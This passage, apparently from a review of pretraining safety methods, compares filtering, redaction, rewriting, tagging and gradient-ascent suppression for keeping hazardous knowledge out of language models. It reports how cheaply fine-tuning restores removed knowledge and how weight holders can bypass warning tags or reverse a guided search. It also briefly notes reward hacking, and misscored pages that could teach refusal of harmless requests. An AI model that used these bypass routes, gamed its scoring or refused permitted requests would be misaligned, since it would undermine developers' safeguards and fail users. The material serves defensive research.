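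They also cut individual toxic sentences out of web pages, which is closer to what a developer would do with hazardous passages. A lenient threshold removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the content and a strict one removed 29% to 35%. The strict threshold generally gave better test scores, so deleting many sentences from the middle of pages doesn't necessarily harm a model, but they chose the lenient one because they needed the text.

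However, personal data is much easier to redact than hazardous knowledge. Soldaini and colleagues could find phone numbers with simple text patterns because they all look alike, but hazardous passages have no fixed form. A model may also be able to infer a missing step from other documents, as a later section discusses, whereas nobody can work out a missing phone number from the rest of a page.

### From medicine to real hazards

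Medicine is a convenient stand-in because it is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary. Rathi and Radford could also set its boundaries, and they left out public health, psychology and non-medical biochemistry. A hazardous passage in a biology paper may use the same words as the harmless passages around it, so a classifier would have to distinguish them by what the words mean together. It would probably make more errors as a result, and good filters are very sensitive to errors.

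Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that this could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. They also relied on labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a developer training the most capable model yet has no stronger model to do the labelling.

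Another problem, which Rathi and Radford acknowledge, is that their classifier identifies tokens that are about medicine, while a developer wants to remove the tokens that make a model better at it. These overlap only partly. The name of a hospital is medical but teaches a model almost nothing about treating patients, while a passage on statistics or laboratory technique may help a lot without mentioning medicine. Rathi and Radford suggest directly estimating how much each piece of text influences the unwanted capability and filtering on that instead, but they haven't tested it.

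## Can hazardous text be rewritten into something safe to train on?

Redaction leaves gaps in a document. A language model can close them by writing a new version that reads normally throughout, and what the new version teaches depends on the instructions. Take the sentence about Harwick's doctors:

| Instruction | Possible result | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the facts, change the frame | "Its doctors cure marsh fever with two grams of corvaline, a drug that is dangerous to take without medical advice." | The drug, the dose and a warning |
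| Remove the dangerous detail | "Its doctors can cure marsh fever." | That a cure exists |
| Replace it with a falsehood | "Its doctors cure marsh fever with a spoonful of honey." | A wrong cure |

Only the second and third instructions could reduce a model's knowledge. The first, recontextualisation, leaves the drug and the dose in the text, so at best it improves the model's behaviour. Researchers have tested recontextualisation at the largest scale of the three.

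### Keeping the facts and changing the frame

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried recontextualisation on 1.7-billion-parameter models. They had GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of web pages from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (highly unsafe), then trained a small classifier on the grades. They scored the corpus with both this classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, and used the higher score.

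Their scale measures how well a page suits a general audience. Mild swearing gets a 1, stereotypes or a brief mention of weapons get a 3, and hate speech or instructions for harmful acts get a 5. A politely worded technical paper with hazardous content could therefore score low.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weights model from Meta, rewrote the pages scored 1 to 3. For each page, the program picked a random format, such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child, usually for middle-school pupils. The prompts asked the model to keep every core idea, explain why the sensitive ones are sensitive, and make each sentence safe even out of context. The rewriting produced over 100 billion tokens.

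For pages that scored 4 or 5, a language model instead wrote a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. Llama then turned these dialogues into educational articles, with instructions to focus on the ethical principle instead of the particular request. Little technical content is likely to survive both steps, so for these pages the method is closer to dropping the document and adding a moral lesson than to rewriting it.

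To compare the treatments, Maini and colleagues pretrained models on different mixtures and gave them all the same instruction and safety training. They then fine-tuned each model on school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and measured the attack success rate:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8% | |
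| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| The same, plus rewrites of pages with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

Keeping only the safest text made the model easier to attack, and adding the rewrites more than reversed that effect. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their results it made the smallest difference of the three additions. It was also added last, when there was less room for improvement, so the table doesn't show which addition is best.

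The result fits their suspicion that a model needs to understand harm to avoid it. But the rewrites also added a huge amount of explicit commentary on why things are harmful, and that commentary might have worked just as well without the facts from the flagged pages. *Alignment Pretraining* gives some support to this second explanation, since positive synthetic documents produced most of the effect there and filtering added little. A fairer test would add the same amount of moral commentary on subjects unrelated to the flagged pages.

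The rewrites don't have to be there from the start. Some of the same researchers tested this in a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the treated text at the beginning, after 20%, after 60% or never. Until then, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary sampling, the models that began at 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the one that never saw treated text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 0% or 20% worked better. By contrast, Rathi and Radford found that masking lost most of its effect when it began late, but they were using it to keep knowledge out of the model.

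### Did the models know less?

None of these experiments tested whether the models learned less hazardous knowledge, and there is little reason to expect that they did. The rewrites were meant to preserve the information in the pages. The biography experiments suggest that restating a fact in several formats can even help a model learn it. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), which studies how to transfer safety from a *Safety Pretraining* model to other models, explicitly makes no guarantee of "complete removal of hazardous knowledge".

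It isn't clear that recontextualisation saves useful facts that dropping would lose. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text risks losing significant factual coverage. But their model trained only on safe text averaged 42.7% on nine general tests, against 42.8% for raw text and 43.5% with the rewrites. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it did better without the rewrites (34.6%) than with them (33.0%).

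Sam and colleagues found the reverse. Their model scored 12.7% on TriviaQA when trained with treated text from the beginning and 6.0% when trained on safe text alone. Both scores are much lower than the other team's, even though the models were the same size and the training corpora were similar, so the two teams probably ran the test differently. Neither result covers the ordinary science in hazardous technical documents, which is what a developer would most want to keep.

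The formats are also a problem. A script for twelve-year-olds may explain racism well, but a virology review rewritten in that form would lose most of the ordinary virology. A developer could instead ask for a graduate-level text that keeps the facts and the warnings, but that text would also keep the hazardous details at full precision.

### Removing the dangerous detail

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use two language models to change particular words while rewriting offensive text. They ask the first, with 3 billion parameters, to rewrite a hateful post so that it is acceptable. They fine-tune the second, with half a billion parameters, on hateful posts so that it tends to predict hateful words.

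Both models assign probabilities to the next token at every step of the rewrite. If $\delta$ measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, the strength of the correction is

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

A difference of 0.1 gives a strength of about 0.09, and a difference of 1 gives about 0.41. The program finds the tokens that the hateful model scores most highly relative to the rewriter, and lowers the rewriter's scores for them. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the scores of more tokens, and lowers each score by more. The rewriter produces the whole text again, and the correction applies wherever the two models' scores differ. No separate step marks toxic passages, although Shao and colleagues describe the process as locating toxic spans.

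The program writes 18 versions of each post, at six levels of randomness, and picks the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the rewritten posts. They then sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic:

| Treatment of GPT2-XL | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
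|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Best earlier methods | 42% |
| Rewrites from the prompt alone | 48% |
| Full method | 18% |

On prompts about disability, which were left out of the rewriting data, the rate fell from 40% to 19%. The correction mattered less for a stronger model, LLaMA2-7B, where rewrites from the prompt alone cut the rate from 59% to 25%.

These are large effects, but the experiment provides little evidence about pretraining. GPT2-XL had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, and the fine-tuning used only 640 short rewritten posts. Such limited fine-tuning can change a model's style without removing anything it learned in pretraining. Shao and colleagues also didn't compare the result with fine-tuning on 640 harmless texts from elsewhere, or with dropping hateful posts before pretraining.

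Their examples show why this approach would be risky for technical hazards. In one, the rewriter replaced a slur for Jews with an ordinary word but kept the claim that they are in control. In another, it changed a threat to stab members of a Muslim family into a wish to "intervene harshly". Rewarding similarity to the original encourages the rewriter to preserve harmful meaning in this way. On a page about corvaline, the same reward would favor keeping the dose, as rewriting for quality does.

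Private facts make a better stand-in, since the aim is to remove the information itself. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, invented 10,000 companies. Each company's record named its current chief executive, which they treated as public, and its next one, which they treated as private. They had a language model rewrite the records without the private facts, and also made a version with a commercial service that detects and redacts personal data. They then fine-tuned small versions of Google's Gemini on questions and answers from each version:

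| Training data | Public facts recalled | Private facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted by the detection service | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

The detection service removed every personal name, while rewriting removed only the private ones and let the model keep about three-quarters of its recall of public facts. A developer would similarly want rewriting to remove only the hazardous part of a page that mentions both the cattle fair and the cure.

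However, the test was easy in some respects. The records had a fixed structure that labelled the next chief executive as such, whereas nothing in a technical paper labels the step that makes it hazardous. Each private fact also belonged to one invented company, so the models couldn't learn it from another page that the rewriter had missed. The models had also finished pretraining before they saw any of these records. The result shows that selective removal can work when the rewriter can tell exactly what to remove.

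Redaction may be enough when a filter can tell which part of a document is hazardous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters that remove or redact personal data, but detection tailored to individual harms is still to come. Rewriting is more useful when the dangerous detail runs through several sentences, or when the surrounding text would reveal what was removed.

### Replacing facts with falsehoods

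If a model has learned a wrong dose, an attacker might have to undo that belief before teaching it the right one. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea because researchers at Anthropic had already planted false beliefs in models with synthetic documents. O'Brien's team had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the 24,453 biology papers also used in their fine-tuning attacks. The first changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways a non-expert wouldn't notice. The second kept the subject of each paragraph but filled it with misplaced school-level biology, making much of it nonsense.

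O'Brien and colleagues mixed the false papers into the last phase of pretraining for models with filtered data. On multiple-choice questions, these models seemed slightly slower to relearn the subject under attack. On the other tests, the false papers didn't help and often raised the scores for hazardous knowledge. The researchers found no convincing evidence that adding the papers improved on filtering alone. They also fine-tuned the smaller *Safety Pretraining* models on answers that complied with harmful requests but gave wrong instructions, and this too was largely ineffective against attacks.

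They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit hints in the test questions. They also suspect that the falsehoods weren't consistent with one another, because Claude had rewritten each passage separately. Inconsistency could be a serious problem even for a simple fact. Suppose 40 pages give the dose of corvaline and a classifier flags 36 of them. If the rewriter invents a different wrong dose for each, every wrong dose appears once and the right one four times, so the right dose is still the most common. If the rewriter used the same wrong dose on all 36 pages, it would outnumber the right one nine to one.

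The developer would therefore need a list of false facts that agree with each other, and would have to use it across the whole corpus. But a well-planted falsehood also does more harm to honest users, who might ask about marsh fever and get a confident wrong answer. In the earlier example of a million documents, this treatment would also put errors into 1,100 harmless ones flagged by mistake. Dropping those documents would lose the information in them, but wouldn't train the model on errors.

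### How the rewriter can fail

A language model asked to rewrite a hazardous document may refuse, since developers train most models to avoid hazardous subjects. Shao and colleagues reduced this risk by starting the model's answer with a phrase that introduced the rewritten text. They searched the rewrites for stock phrases such as "as an AI", read the matches and found no refusals. Hazardous technical text might cause more refusals. If the model refuses, the developer should drop the document, because using the original would keep the hazard in the training data.

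The rewriter may also leave in what it should remove.

For *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset of messages about self-harm, researchers asked models to rewrite forum posts for other settings while preserving the severity of the risk. Two reviewers checked 180 rewrites each, and about 10% did not preserve the severity.

At a similar failure rate, rewriting hazardous text would leave much more of it in the training data than dropping it would. In the million-document example, dropping leaves 100 hazardous documents. If a rewriter fails on 10% of the 900 hazardous documents that were flagged, another 90 keep their hazardous content, for a total of 190.

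Running the hazard classifier again on the rewrites would catch some of these failures, but the classifier may respond more to a document's subject than to its dangerous details. Maini and colleagues counted harmful phrases before and after rewriting and found far fewer afterwards. They point out that the count shouldn't reach zero, because an explanation of a danger has to mention it. Counting phrases therefore can't show whether a document warns about a danger or gives instructions for causing it.

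Rewriters also leave out harmless content. When Maini and colleagues first asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, the model often skipped critical information. A second prompt, which asked for a disclaimer and an educational context, produced wordy text that still omitted key points. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked best.

Even with the final prompts, rewriting could drop facts and add new ones. One page described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the excerpt of the rewrite that Maini and colleagues print, a child asks a parent about the picture, and neither mentions Duluth or 1920. The child says the people were hanging from trees, which the original page doesn't say.

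Smaller models tend to change too much when they rewrite text. Jiang and colleagues tested models on more than 20,000 sentences containing 108 kinds of personal data, and on sentences with similar but harmless numbers. Gemini Pro 1.5 removed 99% of the personal data with 80% precision. Smaller models removed about as much but altered many more harmless numbers. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples made it outperform Gemini Pro 1.5. When the researchers put examples in the prompt instead, precision eventually fell if all the examples contained personal data, and adding harmless sentences fixed this. Someone building a rewriter for hazardous text should probably show it many harmless technical passages that it must leave unchanged.

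Scoring mistakes can also cause harmless pages to be rewritten in the wrong way. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. Maini and colleagues chose other models for scoring, but their combined classifier still scored some harmless pages too high. A harmless page scored 4 would become a dialogue in which an assistant refuses a harmless request, and enough of these dialogues could teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

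Rewriting can also make style less varied. The share of distinct word pairs in GPT2-XL's continuations fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after it was fine-tuned on the detoxified posts. But Jiang and colleagues found that rewritten 4chan posts were about as varied as the originals, and much more varied than conversations a model generated from scratch. Staying close to a real document seems to preserve variety. A rewriter may also pass on some of its own traits, which a later section covers.

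### What rewriting costs

Suppose a developer flags 10 billion tokens, a little under 2% of a 550-billion-token corpus, and rewrites them with an 8-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter for each token read or written, and with new text as long as the old, the total is

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (10^{10} + 10^{10}) = 3.2 \times 10^{20}$$

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus takes about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, at six per parameter for each token. Rewriting adds about 1.4% to that, while the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues added less than 1%. Rewriting would take somewhat more processor time than the operation count suggests, because models use processors less efficiently when they write, one token at a time, than when they read.

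The cost rises quickly with a more careful method or a broader definition of hazard:

| Rewriting job | Operations | Share of the training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens, 8-billion-parameter rewriter | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model |
| The same, with 18 versions of each document | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 13% of the same model |
| 10 billion tokens, 70-billion-parameter rewriter | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 12% of the same model |
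| 100 billion tokens, 8-billion-parameter rewriter | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 52% of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens |

The last row roughly matches the scale of *Safety Pretraining*, assuming that its rewrites were as long as the originals. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a whole dataset, the worst case, would cost about a third as much as training on it. They add that later training runs can reuse the rewritten text, which spreads the cost.

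For a narrow hazard, compute is therefore a minor obstacle, and checking the rewrites is harder. Ten billion tokens is 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If experts read 300 randomly chosen rewrites and find no remaining hazard, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would leave 100,000 failed rewrites in the corpus. A developer who drops the flagged documents instead doesn't need this check.

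## Does it help to label flagged text or to train against it?

Developers have to check rewritten documents because a rewriter may leave the hazard in. Tagging and suppression avoid this check because they use the flagged documents unchanged. A developer might use tagging to improve a model's behaviour, and suppression to reduce its knowledge.

### Marking each sentence as good or bad

An early form of tagging is conditional training, which Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored every sentence of the training text for toxicity and put a special "good" or "bad" token in front of it. The model then trained on all of the text in the ordinary way. To generate text, they prompted the model with the good token. Korbak adds in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that they set the probability of both special tokens to zero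 during generation, so the model couldn't switch to bad text partway through.

A model trained on unlabelled text learns a single mixture of polite and rude continuations. If the text is labelled, the model learns what tends to follow each label, and the developer can use the labels to request only polite text. Labelling single sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents.

The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. A classifier rated the toxicity of their output from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. Dropping the worst documents also worked well. But in two other tests, on leaking personal data and on untidy computer code, dropping harmed general ability more than any other method. Weighting sentences by their score, the closest method to downweighting, reduced bad output only slightly.

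Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the labels later in training. On personal data, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better). Models trained with labels for only the last half or last tenth of training scored 0.0018 and 0.0023.

None of this made the models safe against a determined attacker. The researchers had another language model spend ten rounds searching for prompts that drew out bad text. Models given conditional training resisted these prompts far better than those trained in the ordinary way, but the scores for bad text kept rising and showed no sign of levelling off.

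### A warning token inside unsafe text

For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues used a single warning token. They inserted it at random positions in every passage that their classifiers had scored as unsafe, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never put it in safe text. (They also tried 3% and 10%, which worked less well.)

The model learns to predict the warning token like any other, so the probability it gives that token works as a running estimate of danger. If the model puts the chance that a passage is unsafe at 80%, and a warning comes next 5% of the time in unsafe passages, it should give the warning a probability of about 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. In clearly safe text, that probability should be close to zero.

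Maini and colleagues use this estimate in a procedure called Safe Beam Search, which builds several possible answers at once:

1. Extend each partial answer with each of the most likely next tokens.
2. For every extended answer, calculate the probability that a warning token would come next.
3. Discard the half of the answers with the highest probability of a warning.
4. Keep the most likely of the remaining answers, and repeat.

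If a user asks about marsh fever, the candidates might include "Take two grams of" and "Ask a doctor about". The warning token should be more likely after the first, so the search would tend to drop it. The search always discards half of the candidates, so it picks the safest one even when all of them are harmful.

Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their models on school maths problems and then measured the attack success rate:

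| Pretraining text | Where the tags were | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Nowhere | 38.8% |
| Raw | In instruction training only | About 30% |
| With rewrites, refusals and moral education | Nowhere | 20.0% |
| With rewrites, refusals and moral education | In pretraining | About 8% |

They compare the 8% with the 30% and conclude that tags must be present from pretraining. But the treated text had lowered the rate to 20% without tags, so tags and the guided search probably account for about 12 of those 22 points. They also don't say whether both figures rely on the guided search. A fairer test would use the same treated text for both models and vary only when the tags appear.

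Sam and colleagues come closer to that test. The guided search gave the safest answers when tagging began at the start of pretraining, and those models' internal states also separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly. However, those models had also seen the most tagged text, so the benefit may come from the amount of tagged text rather than the timing. But when the researchers used an algorithm to find strings of characters that make a model comply, the guided search resisted better in models that began with only safe text and first saw tags after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Early tagging also made the search refuse slightly more harmless requests, though more of the answers it gave were helpful.

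### The model still learns what the tagged text says

A model still learns the hazardous facts in tagged text, as Chen and colleagues objected. Korbak and colleagues considered this an advantage because they wanted models to learn from bad text without imitating it. That makes sense for offensive language, but not for technical hazards, where the knowledge itself is dangerous.

The protection also depends on who runs the model. A company that runs it on its own servers can always use the guided search, but anyone who downloads the weights can ignore the tag and use ordinary sampling, or reverse the search to keep the answers most likely to lead to a warning. With conditional training, an attacker could start the text with the bad token.

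Labels can also fail to affect what a model believes. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to believe the claim. A post on the forum LessWrong, *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, restates this more generally, saying that a model trained on false claims with a disclaimer often behaves as if the disclaimer weren't there.

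The post contrasts this with inoculation prompting. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, so developers tell the model during training that such exploits are allowed. When they leave out this permission afterwards, the model often exploits flaws much less. The effect of adding a few words therefore ranges from large to almost none, depending on details that researchers don't yet understand well.

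These experiments used plain words in training after pretraining, so their results may not carry over to special tokens used in pretraining. Conditional training may work better because the developer supplies the good token again whenever the model generates text. But *Negation Neglect* gives reason to doubt that a warning label would stop a model from absorbing a hazardous fact.

### Taking steps in the wrong direction

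Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL tested suppression in *DETER*. They used medicine as the stand-in and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Their method combines suppression with dropping:

1. Rank all documents by medical content, and drop the highest-scoring ones until they account for 20% of the corpus's tokens.
2. Train on the remaining documents in the ordinary way.
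3. Every 50 steps, take one suppression step on a batch from the most medical documents, which account for the top 5% of tokens.

The suppression step is gradient ascent, which changes the parameters in the direction that makes the loss larger. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes), the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta)$$

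where $\ell$ is the loss on the medical batch, $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength. Glarou and Jaggi used $c = 5$ for most models and $c = 3$ for the largest.

Gradient ascent pushes down unlikely tokens harder than the unlikelihood penalty described earlier. If a model gives probability $p$ to a medical token, gradient ascent lowers that token's raw score with a force proportional to $1-p$, and the unlikelihood penalty does so with a force proportional to $p$. When $p$ is 0.01, these factors are 0.99 and 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore keeps pushing long after the model has stopped predicting the token, which helps explain why it tends to damage general ability when developers apply it to a finished model. In *DETER*, the 50 ordinary steps between suppression steps can repair much of that damage.

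Suppressing the flagged documents during pretraining seems to be essential. Glarou and Jaggi found that this took 13.5 times as much text to undo as dropping the documents alone. When they instead applied gradient ascent on the same documents to a finished 521-million-parameter model, undoing it took only 1.06 times as much text as undoing dropping alone.

Glarou and Jaggi's results also depended on keeping the optimiser's running averages of past gradients separate for ordinary and suppression steps. When they shared the averages in a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, and the model was no harder to retrain.

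Suppression increases training computation by about 2% and memory use by between a third and a half. It also seems to need to be combined with dropping. In the smallest model, suppression alone made medicine harder to relearn, but it reduced general ability more than the combination did for the same resistance to relearning. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model might have room to keep learning medicine from the ordinary training steps despite the suppression.

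### What suppression adds, and what it costs

To measure recovery, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a biomedical archive, until it predicted other PubMed papers as well as an untreated model did. The table gives the results for 1.03 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much each treatment raised the loss on correct answers to exam questions, compared with no treatment:

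| Treatment | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | PubMed tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Redaction | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Dropping, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Dropping with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

Suppression took about 20 times as much text to undo as dropping and nine times as much as redaction. It also damaged biology much less than redaction. Suppression raised the loss on biology by 0.59, which means that the model typically gives each token of a correct answer a probability about 45% lower than the untreated model does, compared with 36% lower after dropping alone. In general subjects, the probability is about 15% lower with suppression and 3% lower without it. The damage to biology was worse in the smallest model, where suppression raised the loss by 1.01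 and redaction by 0.80.

The factor of 20 is imprecise because each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens. The model with dropped documents recovered after only two or three steps, and the suppressed model after about 51. The factor is therefore about 26 if the first model took two steps and 17 if it took three. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once.

Suppression's advantage over dropping grew with model size. Undoing suppression took 3 times as much text as undoing dropping at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much at 1.03 billion. But larger models also had more pretraining, and as a share of pretraining tokens, the text needed to undo suppression fell from about 0.017% in the smallest model to 0.010% in the largest.

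Starting suppression later made the medical knowledge harder to restore but did more damage to related biology knowledge. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting after 60% of pretraining raised the recovery factor from 13.5 to 16 and the increase in loss on biology answers from 0.70 to 1.02. Rathi and Radford found that masking worked much worse when it started late, but Glarou and Jaggi dropped the medical documents from the beginning and delayed only the suppression.

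### Why redaction did worse than in earlier work

As mentioned earlier, redaction had a much smaller advantage over dropping in this test than in Rathi and Radford's (2.2 times as much text to undo, against about nine times). The two teams used the same web corpus and the same kind of fine-tuning attack, but their set-ups differed in other ways:

| | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
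| Largest model | 1.8 billion parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
| Dropping | 18% of documents, balancing precision and recall | 20% of tokens, to catch 99% of medical documents |
| Redaction | Threshold balancing precision and recall | 15% to 20% of tokens, to keep general performance similar |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Muon |

Model size probably explains part of the gap. Redaction's advantage was greatest in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, so it might have been even greater at 1.8 billion parameters.

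Glarou and Jaggi's more aggressive document filter is another likely reason. The two teams' filters removed a similar share of their data, but Glarou and Jaggi labelled fewer documents as medical. More than half of what they dropped was not medical by their own labels.

The optimiser may matter too, because an attack with Muon is faster. When the flagged documents were dropped, the smallest model recovered after 0.13 million tokens if both pretraining and the attack used Muon, and after 0.27 million if both used AdamW. Differences between treatments are hard to measure when recovery takes only a few steps. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

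### Minutes of extra work

All of these recoveries take very little training. The 2.09 million tokens that undid suppression are about as long as 18 novels. At six operations per parameter for each token, training on them takes about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which a single modern AI processor can do in a few minutes at most. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 146 times as much text. Even 20 times any of these amounts would be a small amount of training.

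However, these budgets probably understate how long it takes to restore medical knowledge. When the suppressed 521-million-parameter model had caught up on PubMed text, its loss on correct medical answers was still 2.32 above the untreated model's. With dropping alone, the gap at the same point was 1.54, slightly larger than before the fine-tuning (1.37). The attack apparently taught the models to predict the language of research papers but taught them little about the exam questions.

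The same measure weakens the case for suppression over redaction. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to 8 million and 16 million tokens. By the end, the suppressed models did about as badly on medical questions as the redacted ones, and still did worse than the models protected only by dropping documents. They didn't test suppression and redaction together, though the combination might work better than either alone.

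Text about a real hazard would also be much rarer than medical text. The suppression steps use about 2% as many tokens as ordinary training, and there was plenty of medical text for them. If hazardous documents made up only 0.1% of a corpus that the model sees once, the same schedule would go through them about 20 times. The model might then learn to do badly on those documents without getting much worse at the subject.

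False positives are more harmful under suppression too. Dropping a harmless document only removes one source of its content, but suppression trains the model against that content. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used a much stricter threshold for suppression than for dropping. Of the test documents above it, 94% were medical, though it caught only about half of all the medical documents. That precision would be hard to reach with a classifier for a rare hazard. At the high threshold in the earlier example of a million documents, precision was 80%, so a fifth of the documents used for suppression would be harmless. Many of those would probably come from the neighbouring sciences that the developer wants to keep.

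## What hazardous knowledge can survive treatment, and how would one find it?

A model can still know a hazardous fact after a developer has treated every flagged document as planned. Earlier sections described how fine-tuning can restore the fact and how a user can supply it in the prompt. The model might also learn it from the treated training text, by inferring it from harmless documents or by reading a copy that nobody flagged or a rewrite that left it intact.

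### Working a fact out from harmless documents

Suppose a developer removes every statement of the dose of corvaline, a marsh fever drug. One remaining page reports that Harwick's pharmacy used 600 grams of the drug in May, and another reports that Harwick's doctors treated 300 people for marsh fever that month. Neither page is hazardous alone, but together they imply a dose of two grams per patient.

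Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models make this kind of inference during training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and five code-named cities. For example, the model learned that "City 50337" is about 16,900 km from Sydney. They added noise to the distances and used no known city within 2,000 km of a code-named one. Each of their ten models saw about 5,000 examples per code-named city. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning, compared with 20% for choosing at random among the five.

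This is weaker evidence about hazards than it looks. GPT-3.5 already contained a lot of information about Paris, so it only had to recognise a familiar place, and thousands of examples all pointed to the same answer. However, recognition doesn't fully explain the results, because the models could also write out arithmetic functions such as x + 883 after seeing only inputs and outputs, though they had trouble with more complicated functions.

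Wang, Engels and colleagues later had mixed results when they tried to reproduce the effect on Gemma 3 12B, using the city and function tasks, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). Fine-tuning all the layers produced almost no inference, but fine-tuning a single layer worked well on the function they studied most closely and partly worked on the cities. They suggest that the training mostly pushes the model towards a concept it already has. If so, a model would have more trouble inferring a hazardous step that is new to it.

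Treutlein and colleagues judged that the models of the time were unlikely to do this in contexts that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared. Current models are far more capable, and they can reason step by step before answering, which the experiment did not allow. A model that remembers both Harwick pages could divide 600 by 300. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless text that has passed a filter.

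### Removing the sentences that state a fact

Two experiments from 2026 tested what happens to ordinary facts when researchers remove the sentences that state them. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took an English model with 572 million parameters and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They then asked about 500 facts in Persian, such as where Einstein died, with four plausible wrong answers for each:

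| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| None (English model only) | | 26.0% |

Persian training raised the score by 20.6 points, and about two-thirds of that gain remained after removing every sentence that named both parts of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton. Some of the remaining gain could have come from English, but even on facts that the models got wrong in English, the removal lowered the score only from 32.1% to 30.1%. Oji and colleagues suspect that the models learned from neighbouring sentences, since a sentence that names Einstein may be followed by "he died in Princeton". Removing every sentence that named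 the subject worked much better, but it removed 14 times as much text.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models from scratch on Wikipedia. For each fact a model had learned, they removed the sentences naming both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences naming only one, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

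That figure understates the effect. The original model got about 660 of the facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong, or about 40%. The net fall was smaller because the filtered model also got around 160 facts right that the original had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues think this happened because removing "Warsaw" also removed a wrong answer that the model might otherwise have given to questions about other capitals.

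The filtered model still answered correctly for about 60% of the facts whose sentences had been removed from its training data. Some of those answers were probably good guesses, since a model can often guess a person's birthplace from their name. A precise technical detail is harder to guess, and fewer pages mention it. These results matter most for redaction, because it leaves the neighbouring sentences in place, while dropping the whole document removes them too.

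### Copies, near-copies and translations

Web pages quote, repost and lightly edit one another, so a treated document may have untreated copies. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word after seeing the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still finish up to 40% of the passages.

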